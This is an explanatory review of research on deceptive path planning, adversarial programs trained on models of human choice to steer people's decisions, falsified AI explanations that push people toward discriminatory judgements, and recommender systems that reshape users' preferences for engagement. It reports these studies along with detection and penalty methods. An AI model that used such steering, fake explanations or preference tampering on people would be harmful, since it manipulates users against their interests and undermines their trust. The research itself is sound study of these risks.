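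Under the ambiguity rule, the agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal, and picks the one that would leave an observer most uncertain about that goal. It ignores a bogus goal once heading there would no longer make sense, because otherwise it tends to zigzag. Under the other rule, the agent favours actions that make little sense for any of the goals.

Liu and colleagues tested both rules on a program that guesses destinations from paths. They measured how far the likeliest false destination was ahead of the true one, averaged over the path. The score was −0.24 for an honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity rule, and −0.13 and −0.01 for mild and strong versions of the irrationality rule. All four scores are negative, so on average the program still rated the true destination as more likely than any false one. The deceptive agents mostly lowered the program's confidence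 in the true destination instead of leading it to a false one. The strong irrationality rule made some paths more than four times as long as the honest ones.

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved limits on how much reward deception can cost. Their observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. They describe behaviour by $x(s,a)$, roughly how often the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and write $x^*$ for the best honest behaviour. In the simplest version, the system maximises

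$$R(x) + \beta\,\lVert x - x^* \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the total reward from behaviour $x$. The second is a bonus for behaving differently from the honest optimum, calculated by summing the squared differences over all states and actions. A designer chooses the weight $\beta$. Kim and colleagues prove that the share of reward lost is at most $\beta$ times a constant that the designer can calculate in advance.

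The test used a simulated computer network with five machines, some real and some decoys. An attacker watches the machines, infers which one matters most and attacks it. Without deception, an attacker using the most advanced of three inference methods always picked a real machine. At $\beta = 0.4$, it never did so in 100 runs, and the system kept at least 98% of its reward. However, in one version of the test, the theorem guarantees 80% of the reward only when $\beta$ is below about 0.24.

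Deception probably sacrificed so little reward partly because the decoys' rewards are only 1% as large as the real machines'. A decoy can therefore behave oddly and lose almost nothing. The theorem also limits only how much reward is lost to deception, and doesn't guarantee that the deception works. With one real machine and four decoys, raising $\beta$ to 0.9 led the attacker to pick the real machine in 42 of 100 runs, about twice as often as random guessing would.

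### Tests with people as observers

The cops and the network attacker are both programs. Three studies used people instead.

Savas and colleagues recruited 320 people online for one experiment and 240 for another. Each person saw part of a path on a grid with obstacles, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. In the first experiment, with two possible goals, the planner's exaggerated path produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as an older method that improves a path by small adjustments. In the second, with four possible goals, the planner beat a simple rule of visiting the nearest decoy first, but its advantage over the small-adjustment method appeared only when people also named their second choice. The planner's assumptions about observers thus held up reasonably well for people who saw one path, once, and who received no warning in the described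 procedure that it might be a trick.

Liu and colleagues warned 69 people that the agent might try to hide its destination, then showed each of them 38 partial paths. When people had seen only a quarter of a path, their guesses were close to random for every agent. The deceptive agents hid their destinations better when there were five possible destinations than when there were three. With three, people who had seen three quarters of a path guessed the ambiguous agent's destination slightly more accurately than the honest agent's, a difference that Liu and colleagues attributed to noise. Early in the honest agent's paths, people on average rated some false destination above the true one, perhaps because the warning had made them suspect a trick.

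Neither experiment tested whether people learn to see through a particular trick. An earlier study by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa suggests that they do. It found that a robot arm's deceptive movements fooled people the first time but stopped working with repetition, according to Ayub, Morales and Banerjee's *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2021). Ayub and colleagues therefore had a simulated robot vary its tricks over 20 rounds. It could exaggerate, switch back and forth between two targets, keep to the middle, or go directly to its target, which can mislead someone who expects a feint. For 30 people the robot chose at random, and for another 30 it became less likely to repeat its last choice.

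The 60 participants moved a slider towards the target they expected. An average error of 0 means the slider was at the true target throughout, and 1 means it was at the false one. From the fifth round on, errors were higher with the adaptive robot than with the random one, but they stayed close to 0.5, the score for leaving the slider in the middle. They were significantly above 0.5 only in the first round. The adaptive robot therefore kept people uncertain for 20 rounds, but there is little sign that they continued to believe something false.

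### When the observer suspects a trick

The main weakness of all this work is that a plan deceives less well the more the real observer differs from the assumed one. Ornik and Topcu tested plans in which the robber is wrong about how often the cops reconsider. Small errors hardly affected the robber's score, but errors of more than ten percentage points could lower it a lot. They also computed a cautious plan for the worst case among rates from 5% to 20%, which earned about 3.5 points per step instead of 3.9. The loss was this small only because the same feint works against all of these cops, and the cautious plan wouldn't help against cops who remember.

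Savas and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model of the observer to future work, and Kim and colleagues do the same for observers who expect deception. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) still assumes a passive observer who expects shortest paths. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that a supervisor checks only now and then, rather than watching constantly. They ran their system on a real boat and a real drone.

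An observer may also start out naive and learn from experience. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 trips past a neural network that guessed the destination about halfway through each trip and was then updated with the answer. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity rule worked well at first, but the network soon learned the patterns it produced. An agent that retrained after every trip also fell behind, because it was always responding to the observer's previous version. Cao and colleagues' method adjusts the starting point from which the agent learns, so that it can adapt to how the observer is likely to change, and this method hid the true goal best. Even so, when the observer's guesses guided a pirate chasing the agent, the agent became more likely to be caught as the trips went on, whichever method it used. The simulation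 also gives the deceiver an advantage, because after each trip it learns exactly how likely the observer thought each goal was, which a real adversary would rarely reveal.

Rostobaya and colleagues deal with suspicion most directly, by looking for an equilibrium, as poker programs do. In their game, a defender sees each of the attacker's moves and then permanently places one unit of defence at one of two goals. The attacker wants to find as little defence as possible at its true goal.

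On the small grid, a naive defender guards whichever goal currently looks likelier under the efficiency rule, and picks at random if they are equally likely. An attacker that goes up first then meets 4 units at A on average, while one that goes right first meets 3.5, so the detour is slightly better. The equilibrium defender instead watches the goal that was likelier at the outset, or either one if they were equally likely, and doesn't use the efficiency rule's probabilities. Whenever the attacker gets closer to the watched goal than ever before, the defender places a unit there. Otherwise it places the unit at the other goal. If the defender chooses which goal to watch by coin toss, an attacker that goes up first still meets 4 units on average, but one that goes right first meets 5.5. That is worse than the 5 it would meet by heading left immediately and hiding nothing.

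Going up first works even against a defender who knows the strategy, because attackers bound for either goal can do it and the defender can't tell them apart. Similarly, a poker player who knows how often an opponent bluffs still can't tell whether a particular bet is a bluff. If the attacker's goal is A with a probability of 60% and B with 40%, attackers bound for B should always take the shared route, and attackers bound for A should take it only two times in three. Since 60% × ⅔ = 40%, the two kinds are then equally common on that route.

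Rostobaya and colleagues ran simulations, without human participants, on grids with random obstacles. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous and exaggerated paths both did worse than the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and exaggerated paths did worst. However, the naive defender did only slightly worse than the equilibrium defender. In one example, against the equilibrium attacker, the naive defender placed an average of 11 units at the true goal, compared with 11.4 for the equilibrium defender.

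The detour works only against an observer who expects efficient movement. The designers of all these planners assumed that expectation rather than having the planners learn it from records of how people behave. The experiments with people tested the assumption afterwards.

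## Adversaries trained on models of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted one program to records of people's choices, trained a second program to steer the first, and then tested whether the second could steer new people. They call the second program an adversary, although they trained one of their adversaries to treat people fairly.

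Unlike Ornik and Topcu's robber, these adversaries earn points for what a person does, such as pressing the left button, not for what the person believes.

### How to build one

The first step is to fit a human model, a program that predicts what a person will do next. Dezfouli and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of it forward as a list of numbers, its internal state. After each trial, the network receives the person's last action, the reward it earned and whatever is now on the screen. It updates its state and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\Theta$ to minimise

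$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

where $a^n_t$ is what person $n$ did on trial $t$, and $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability that the network had given to that action. The sum is small when the network gave high probabilities to what people went on to do. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had earlier fitted such networks to the choices of people with depression and of healthy volunteers.

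The attraction of a network is that nobody has to specify in advance how people learn. Older models do specify it. The best known, Q-learning, keeps an estimated value $V$ for each option. After an outcome $r$, it moves the chosen option's estimate part of the way towards that outcome,

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V),$$

and it picks options with higher estimates more often.

In the second step, the researchers freeze the network's parameters and train the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. On each trial, the adversary decides what the simulated person will see or receive, and the network responds. The adversary earns reward when the response suits its goal. It has to plan ahead because one early payout can affect every later choice. Training it on real people would take far too long. For the two-button task described below, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of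 training settings, ran each for up to 900,000 steps, and simulated 2,000 games to score each result.

The last step is to run the trained adversary on people who took no part in the earlier steps. In the closed-loop version, the frozen network no longer makes choices. It receives the person's actual choices instead, and the adversary uses the network's internal state as a summary of what the person has experienced so far. An open-loop adversary gets no information about the person's choices. It relies on whatever worked best on average against the frozen network, so it can't adjust to, for example, someone who likes to alternate.

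### Two buttons with equal rewards

In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice they saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more rewards.

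The network learned from existing records of 484 people. The closed-loop adversary then played against 157 new people recruited online. They chose the target on 70% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen evenly between the options.

To see how the adversary did this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the human-trained network and tracked where it placed the rewards. In one game it opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the network was likely to choose the target again, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to those trials, using them up where the network was unlikely to see them. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later while barely weakening the network's preference. When the network switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another game the network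 tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for the next trial.

The adversary never states a falsehood. Every face on the screen is accurate, and all 50 rewards are available. A person is likely to conclude that the target square gives rewards more often, and in their own experience it does, because the adversary moves the other square's rewards away from the trials on which they are likely to choose it. Their mistake is to assume that the rewards are a property of the squares, when they depend on a forecast of the person's next choice. The adversary therefore manipulates people through true outcomes, and whether it also deceives them depends on whether that unspoken assumption counts as a false belief that it caused.

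People could defeat the adversary by tossing a coin. The adversary sets the rewards before each toss, so the person has an even chance of collecting each one. Whatever the schedule, the person gets 25 rewards on average and picks the target half the time. Choosing the same square throughout also earns exactly 25. To do better, people have to look for patterns and act on them, which makes their choices predictable enough to exploit. The adversary's method is closer to exploitative play in poker than to an equilibrium bluff.

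The adversary is also fitted to one kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a network that had learned from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then swapped the two adversaries. The table gives the average share of trials on which each opponent chose the target. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* shows that the swapped contests were simulations, so no real person faced the Q-learning adversary.

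| | Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Adversary trained on human choices | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect against the opponent it wasn't trained on. A Q-learner updates its estimate for a square only when it chooses that square, so a few rewards on the target and none on the other square kept it choosing the target 70% to 80% of the time for the first half of the game. The adversary could save most of the target's rewards for the end, when it had to give out the other square's rewards and offset their effect. Against the network trained on human choices, it instead gave out many rewards at the start. The weakness it found in people is therefore not common to all trial-and-error learners.

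The human-trained adversary also did worse against real people than against the network, 70% compared with 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the earlier records. The adversary may also have learned to exploit errors that the network makes but people don't. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Causing mistakes and building trust

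The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, but hold back for a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. One shape in ten was a no-go. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it was open-loop, so it received no information about how each person was doing.

The network learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. They made 9.5 errors on average, while 139 new people made 11.7 when the adversary chose the order. The adversary put more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake. It didn't put them all at the end, presumably because a cluster of no-go shapes would have kept people alert.

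This is the weakest of the three results. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, and someone who knew that attention fades could have thought of the main tactic without a neural network. The researchers also collected the adversary's data after the random-order data, apparently without randomly assigning people to the two conditions, so some of the difference could come from who signed up. But they excluded everyone with 32 or more errors, which would hide part of the effect if the adversary pushed some people over that limit.

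The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the tripled amount. An investor who got back less than a third of the tripled amount lost money on that round.

The network learned from 232 people who played against random repayments. They tended to invest more after a generous repayment. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two closed-loop adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and one to equalize the two players' earnings by the end of the game. The first adversary played 209 people and earned significantly more than random repayments or the second adversary did. The second played 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either alternative.

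The selfish adversary started with high repayments and then cut them sharply. If someone invested very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. In the last round, when there was no future investment to encourage, it returned nothing.

A little algebra explains what the fair adversary did. If the person invests $x$ and the adversary returns a share $r$, the person ends the round with $20 - x + 3xr$ and the adversary with $3x(1-r)$. These are equal when

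$$r = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3x}.$$

For an investment of 10, this is one third, and each side gets 20 units. For an investment of 20, it is one half, and each side gets 30. Below 5, the formula gives a negative number, so the adversary earns less than the person even if it returns nothing. It therefore had to raise investments before it could equalise earnings, and like the selfish adversary, it repaid low early investments generously. A person who starts cautiously can therefore learn little from early generosity about which adversary they are facing.

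Neither adversary sends a message or makes a promise. But the selfish one comes closer to deception than the two-button adversary, because it creates an expectation of fair treatment and then benefits by not meeting it.

### The choice engineering competition

The two-button task comes from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice are better for steering people than the qualitative psychology behind "nudges", which are small changes to how options appear that influence what people pick. Entrants submitted either a fixed schedule of rewards (the static track) or a program that could react to each choice (the dynamic track).

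About $6 \times 10^{46}$ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, too many to try them all, but an entrant with a model of choice can search for the schedule that works best on the model. Dan and Loewenstein demonstrated this on a simulated Q-learner. A simple rule of thumb, which puts all the target's rewards first and the other option's rewards last, led the Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and a dynamic one reached 70%. They also optimised schedules for a different model, CATIE, which combines contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. On the Q-learner, these schedules reached only 53% and 52%, less than the rule of thumb.

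The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and the two papers published in 2025 seem to report different winners. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the model-based approach was the most successful. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule was based on CATIE. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their program RaCaS, which uses no mathematical model of choice, beat every other entry in either track.

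The first account probably covers only the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an earlier manuscript by the organisers as a description of that track, and they compare RaCaS with both the fixed and the dynamic schedules. On this reading, CATIE produced the best fixed schedule, while RaCaS won the dynamic track and had the highest score overall.

RaCaS led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, averaged over two nearly identical versions that 262 people played. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the best fixed schedule was 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other, which implies a rate of about 65% for that schedule.

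The margin within the static track was smaller. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the program's designers recalls that the team's best fixed schedule, based on intuition, reached roughly 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. But Hebrew University describes the CATIE schedule as significantly better than those based on intuition. Both statements could be true if the organisers compared CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group, but then its advantage over the best of them was slight at most. Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, also co-wrote the organisers' results paper. The 2019 announcement had said that winners might be invited to become co-authors.

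RaCaS stands for "regularity as carrot and stick". At first, the program rewards every second press of the target. Later it rewards every third press, then every fourth and every fifth, so that a person who sticks with the target can keep working out the new pattern. Pressing the other option interrupts the pattern, which resumes only when the person commits to the target again. The program puts most of the other option's rewards on the same trials as the target's, when a person who has spotted the pattern is sure to press the target, and saves any left over for the end. Its designers got the idea while testing fixed schedules on themselves and their colleagues, who kept remarking that they had figured out the logic.

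Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, but their experiment doesn't isolate that preference. They partly acknowledge this, saying they can't separate a liking for predictable rewards from a wish for control or a dislike of risk. RaCaS also hides the other option's rewards, much as the trained adversary does, and this might account for a good part of the bias. A version that hid the same rewards but rewarded choices of the target at irregular intervals would help show how much of the bias comes from regularity.

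Comparing the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues obtained with an even split of choices is a fair way to show that their adversary steered people, but a poor way to show what the neural networks added. The competition offers a better comparison. In a separate experiment on the competition's task, their adversary did about as well as a set of rules that two doctoral students wrote by hand, and it beat the better fixed schedules, which ignore the person's choices, by only about five points. Their method is more general, though, because the same procedure also produced adversaries for the go/no-go task and the trust game, while RaCaS works only where there are rewards to arrange in a pattern.

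RaCaS's players collected about 25.4 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by tossing a coin. Those who made 40% to 60% of their choices on the target collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents. This may partly be because rewards influenced how people divided their choices, since a person who happened to find rewards on the other option had a reason to keep choosing it.

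### Steering people through an AI adviser

Researchers have also used models of human behavior to choose which false information to show people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who made judgements with advice from a program. In one task, participants read a short profile of someone and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw the program's prediction and an explanation with a score for how much each item in the profile had contributed to the prediction.

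Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people across four such tasks and fitted a small neural network to the decisions from each task. The networks were 65% to 79% accurate. To create a manipulated explanation, they started from random numbers and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The only restriction was that the sum of the numbers had to support the program's actual prediction.

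Li and Yin chose discriminatory targets. In the income task, they tried to get people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less, and in another task, to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The 310 people who received the manipulated explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw genuine ones, and they generally noticed nothing odd. When Li and Yin used the same technique to encourage better decisions, people's performance improved in most tasks.

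Unlike the two-button adversary, this method depends on a falsehood. An explanation is supposed to describe what the advising program relied on, but Li and Yin computed theirs without access to that program. They used the human model to find the most useful false explanation.

An attacker can also use a model of human choice to decide when to attack. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), 225 people identified birds in photographs with help from an image-recognition program. To make people distrust the program, the researchers altered 5 of the first 16 photographs so that it would get them wrong. For some participants, they picked these photographs at random. For others, they used a model based on 179 people's answers to pick birds that people were confident they could identify themselves. Mistakes on those birds reduced people's later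 reliance on the program more than mistakes on random ones did. But the timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation in one measure of reliance and made no significant difference to another.

### Who is easy to steer, and how anyone might notice

Individuals varied widely around the 70% average. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to explain these differences and to find signs of steering in records of behaviour. They fitted recurrent networks with only four units to data from a two-button task and a go/no-go task. Networks this small are simple enough for researchers to map their attractors, the points where a preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

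For one of these events, pressing a button and getting nothing, the resting point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 against a reinforcement-learning adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of pressing the same button again, as their units suggest, the probability of doing so rises from 44% to 75%. Someone steered in this way tends to keep pressing a button that has stopped giving rewards.

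In the go/no-go task, the resting point for no-go signals moved from −2.81 to +1.32. By the same reading, the chance of a mistaken press would rise from 6% to 79% if no-go signals kept coming. Real no-go signals are rare, so the preference never has time to settle at the new point, and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary added only about two errors per person. A large change in a fitted network can therefore accompany a modest change in people's behavior.

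George and colleagues also report that a person's resting point before any steering predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people they classify as resistant were close to indifferent between the options at the start. The correlation may mainly show that people who started lower had further to move, which would make it less useful for identifying who is at risk. Susceptibility fell by 0.86 units for each extra unit at baseline. If susceptibility means how far the resting point moved, a fall of exactly 1 would mean that people ended up in the same place on average wherever they began, and 0.86 is close to that. Random error in the baseline measurements would also strengthen the correlation.

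To detect manipulation, George and colleagues propose that an auditor fit a small network to each user's activity log, estimate the resting point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose values lie outside the normal range. The auditor would not need access to the company's algorithm, but would need records from people whom nobody was steering. These may be hard to find for a service that has always decided what its users see. Some flagged users may also have become loyal to an option for good reasons. And a company could use the same baseline measurements to find the users who are easiest to steer.

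An auditor who could see the rewards as well as the choices would have a more direct test for the two-button task. In a non-adversarial schedule, the chance that a button carries a reward doesn't depend on whether this person is about to press it. A closed-loop adversary creates that dependence by placing the other button's rewards on trials where it predicts the person will press the target. The auditor could fit a separate model of human choice and check whether its predictions are related to where the rewards were placed.

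### How far the results carry over

A human model is reliable only in situations like those in its training data, but the adversary is rewarded for any sequence of events that makes the model behave as desired. These can include sequences that no real person has ever faced, for which the model's predictions may be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and kept their human models small to reduce it, using networks of ten units for the two-button task and three for the trust game.

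Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Centaur is a language model further trained on human data from 160 psychology experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that it predicted a person's next choice well from their previous ones in the kinds of task it was trained on, but often behaved unlike a person when it had to produce a whole series of choices by itself. In one test, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few trials, but Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it also predicted people's choices less well than a simple model built for that test.

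Accurate next-step predictions can be misleading because people often repeat themselves. A program that always predicts "the same again" will be right most of the time and wrong at exactly the moments when a person changes their mind. An adversary trains on whole games in which the network's own choices feed back into its later ones, so it depends on the ability that Centaur lacked. (Once a closed-loop adversary faces a real person, that person's actual choices keep the network on track.)

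The remedy is to test the adversary on people. Dezfouli and colleagues did this in all three tasks, and much of the effect seen in simulation remained. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains conversational agents on simulated users, including for persuasion, but does not test whether the training transfers to real people.

The tasks also limit the findings. In the two-button game, participants received 40 cents for taking part and could earn at most 50 cents more, so they had little reason to think hard about how the rewards worked. The trust game offered more, since someone who never invested would have kept $2. All three tasks allowed only a few actions, and the program controlled either everything people received or everything they saw. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering" in *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a press release from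 CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked.

Such effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many nudge experiments that found an average effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations) after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because most nudges change one feature of a single decision, while RaCaS controlled the outcome of 100 decisions in a row. The closest real-world equivalent would be a system that also repeatedly decides what each person sees next.

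## Recommender systems that gain by changing what users want

A recommender system is the program that picks the next video, post or product for each user of a platform. Like the adversary in the two-button task, it acts on the same person repeatedly and records every response. Its reward is usually engagement, meaning clicks, likes or time spent. It can raise engagement by learning what a person already likes, or by shifting their tastes toward things that are easier to supply.

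The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* that a program built to maximise clicks will change users' preferences to make them more predictable, because predictable users click more. zdgroff (2021) quoted the passage in an online forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and asked what evidence supported it. The answer depends on how far ahead the system plans and how easily users' tastes change.

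### Why planning ahead creates the incentive

Suppose a feed shows ten videos per session. A user who likes gardening clicks on 5 of 10 gardening videos and 4 of 10 celebrity gossip videos. A session of gossip would give this user a taste for it, and they would then click on 8 of 10 gossip videos.

| First session | Second session | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 5 + 5 = 10 |
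| Gardening | Gossip | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Gossip | Gardening | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Gossip | Gossip | 4 + 8 = 12 |

A system that looks one session ahead compares 5 clicks with 4 and shows gardening both times. A system that plans for both sessions shows gossip, because it gives up one click now and gains three later. If this system values a click in the second session at a fraction $\gamma$ of a click in the first, it shows gossip when $4 + 8\gamma > 5 + 5\gamma$, which means $\gamma$ must be more than one third.

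The initial loss of reward matters less over more sessions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved this for a simple case with two possible sets of tastes and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person yields more reward per step on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

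Systems that optimise only for the immediate response can also do harm. They favour clickbait because it gets clicks, even though it reduces users' trust over time. A system with a longer horizon may not favour it. According to the same paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A one-step system can also acquire the longer-term incentive by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) simulated news recommenders that each looked only one step ahead. They then added population-based training, a common technique that runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Because this selection compares results over a longer period, it can favour a recommender whose earlier choices made its users easier to predict. Users' interests drifted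 sooner, faster and further with population-based training than without it. The researchers tried to remedy this by rotating the recommenders among separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation.

### Estimating tastes, and penalising changes to them

A company that wanted to avoid such effects would need to predict them before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting them from records of what people saw and chose.

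Clicks alone are a poor guide to taste, since someone who sees only gossip can click only on gossip. The method therefore assumes a rule that links tastes to choices:

$$P(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the list taken up by items of type $x$, $u \cdot x$ measures how well the item suits the user's current taste $u$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what suits them. A neural network estimates the user's current taste from their history. The rule turns that estimate into a predicted choice, so the researchers could fit the network to recorded choices, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with their human models. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, they had it produce a list, drew a simulated choice, added both to the history, and repeated the process.

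The test used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences to check the estimates. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all users started near the same point. Over time, their tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users in two regions of the circle chose more consistently, so the system gained more from serving them.

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to plan ahead drove users' tastes into one small region. One that looked only one step ahead did the same, but less strongly. With a feed of random items, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

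The proposed safeguard compares each recommender's effects with "safe shifts", changes in taste that the designers are willing to trust. The paper used two crude versions: no change at all, and the change that would occur with a random feed. The penalised recommender maximises

$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

The first term measures engagement by the user's current taste. The other two score the same items by the taste the user started with and by the taste they would have had after a random feed. In the gardening example, with equal weights and a random feed that doesn't change tastes, two sessions of gossip score 12 + 8 + 8 = 28 and two sessions of gardening score 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the planner now shows gardening.

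The table gives the results when the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current taste | Score by original taste | Score by taste after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31% by recommending items that had no value under users' original tastes. The penalty reversed this, but the penalised planner got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, and less than the plain one-step system. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss as slight.

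A real company would have to train and evaluate with the estimated model of users instead. When the researchers did so, the model overestimated the unpenalised planner's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised planner far ahead, so a designer could use it to choose between the two.

The experiment can't show how common such manipulation is, because the researchers chose a setting in which a planning system would manipulate users. The penalty also doesn't separate manipulation from education, so a feed that gave someone a lasting interest in astronomy would lose points.

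### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called the problem "user tampering" and proposed a test for it. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. To apply the test, researchers need a copy of the training process in which they can switch that effect off.

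Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles for a user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user started with a set chance of clicking on articles from each source. For the "strong left" user, this was 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the other two. Showing users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's positions.

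With left-wing users, the trained recommender mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which few of these users clicked on. Then it switched to left-wing articles and got the extra clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It had nothing to exploit in the centrist user's preferences, so it showed articles that matched them.

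The order makes sense because the system has more chances to recover lost clicks early on. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks on average (40% minus 10%). With 20 recommendations left, this increases total clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by more than 1.5 percentage points. With two left, it would have to raise that chance by more than 15 points.

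A much cruder program, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one did nearly as well. But it also suggests that a platform in this position could stop tampering with users' preferences without losing many clicks. The recommender exploited a susceptibility that the researchers had built into the simulated users. Field experiments would be needed to test whether real people share it, and whether it's strong enough for a recommender to gain by exploiting it.

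### Which version of the person should a system serve?

Even a company that knew exactly how its users' tastes would change would have to decide whether to count their tastes before or after the change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos but would become a conspiracy theorist and want more of them after seeing one. Bob rates the first video at −100 and each later one at +100, so if a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two videos and positive after three.

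The paper compares eight objectives. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easy to please |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
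| Bob's as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on that course |
| Every version of Bob must be at least as well off as without the system | Nothing | Often rules out everything |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are most like the case in the first row, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings are closer to the case in the second row.

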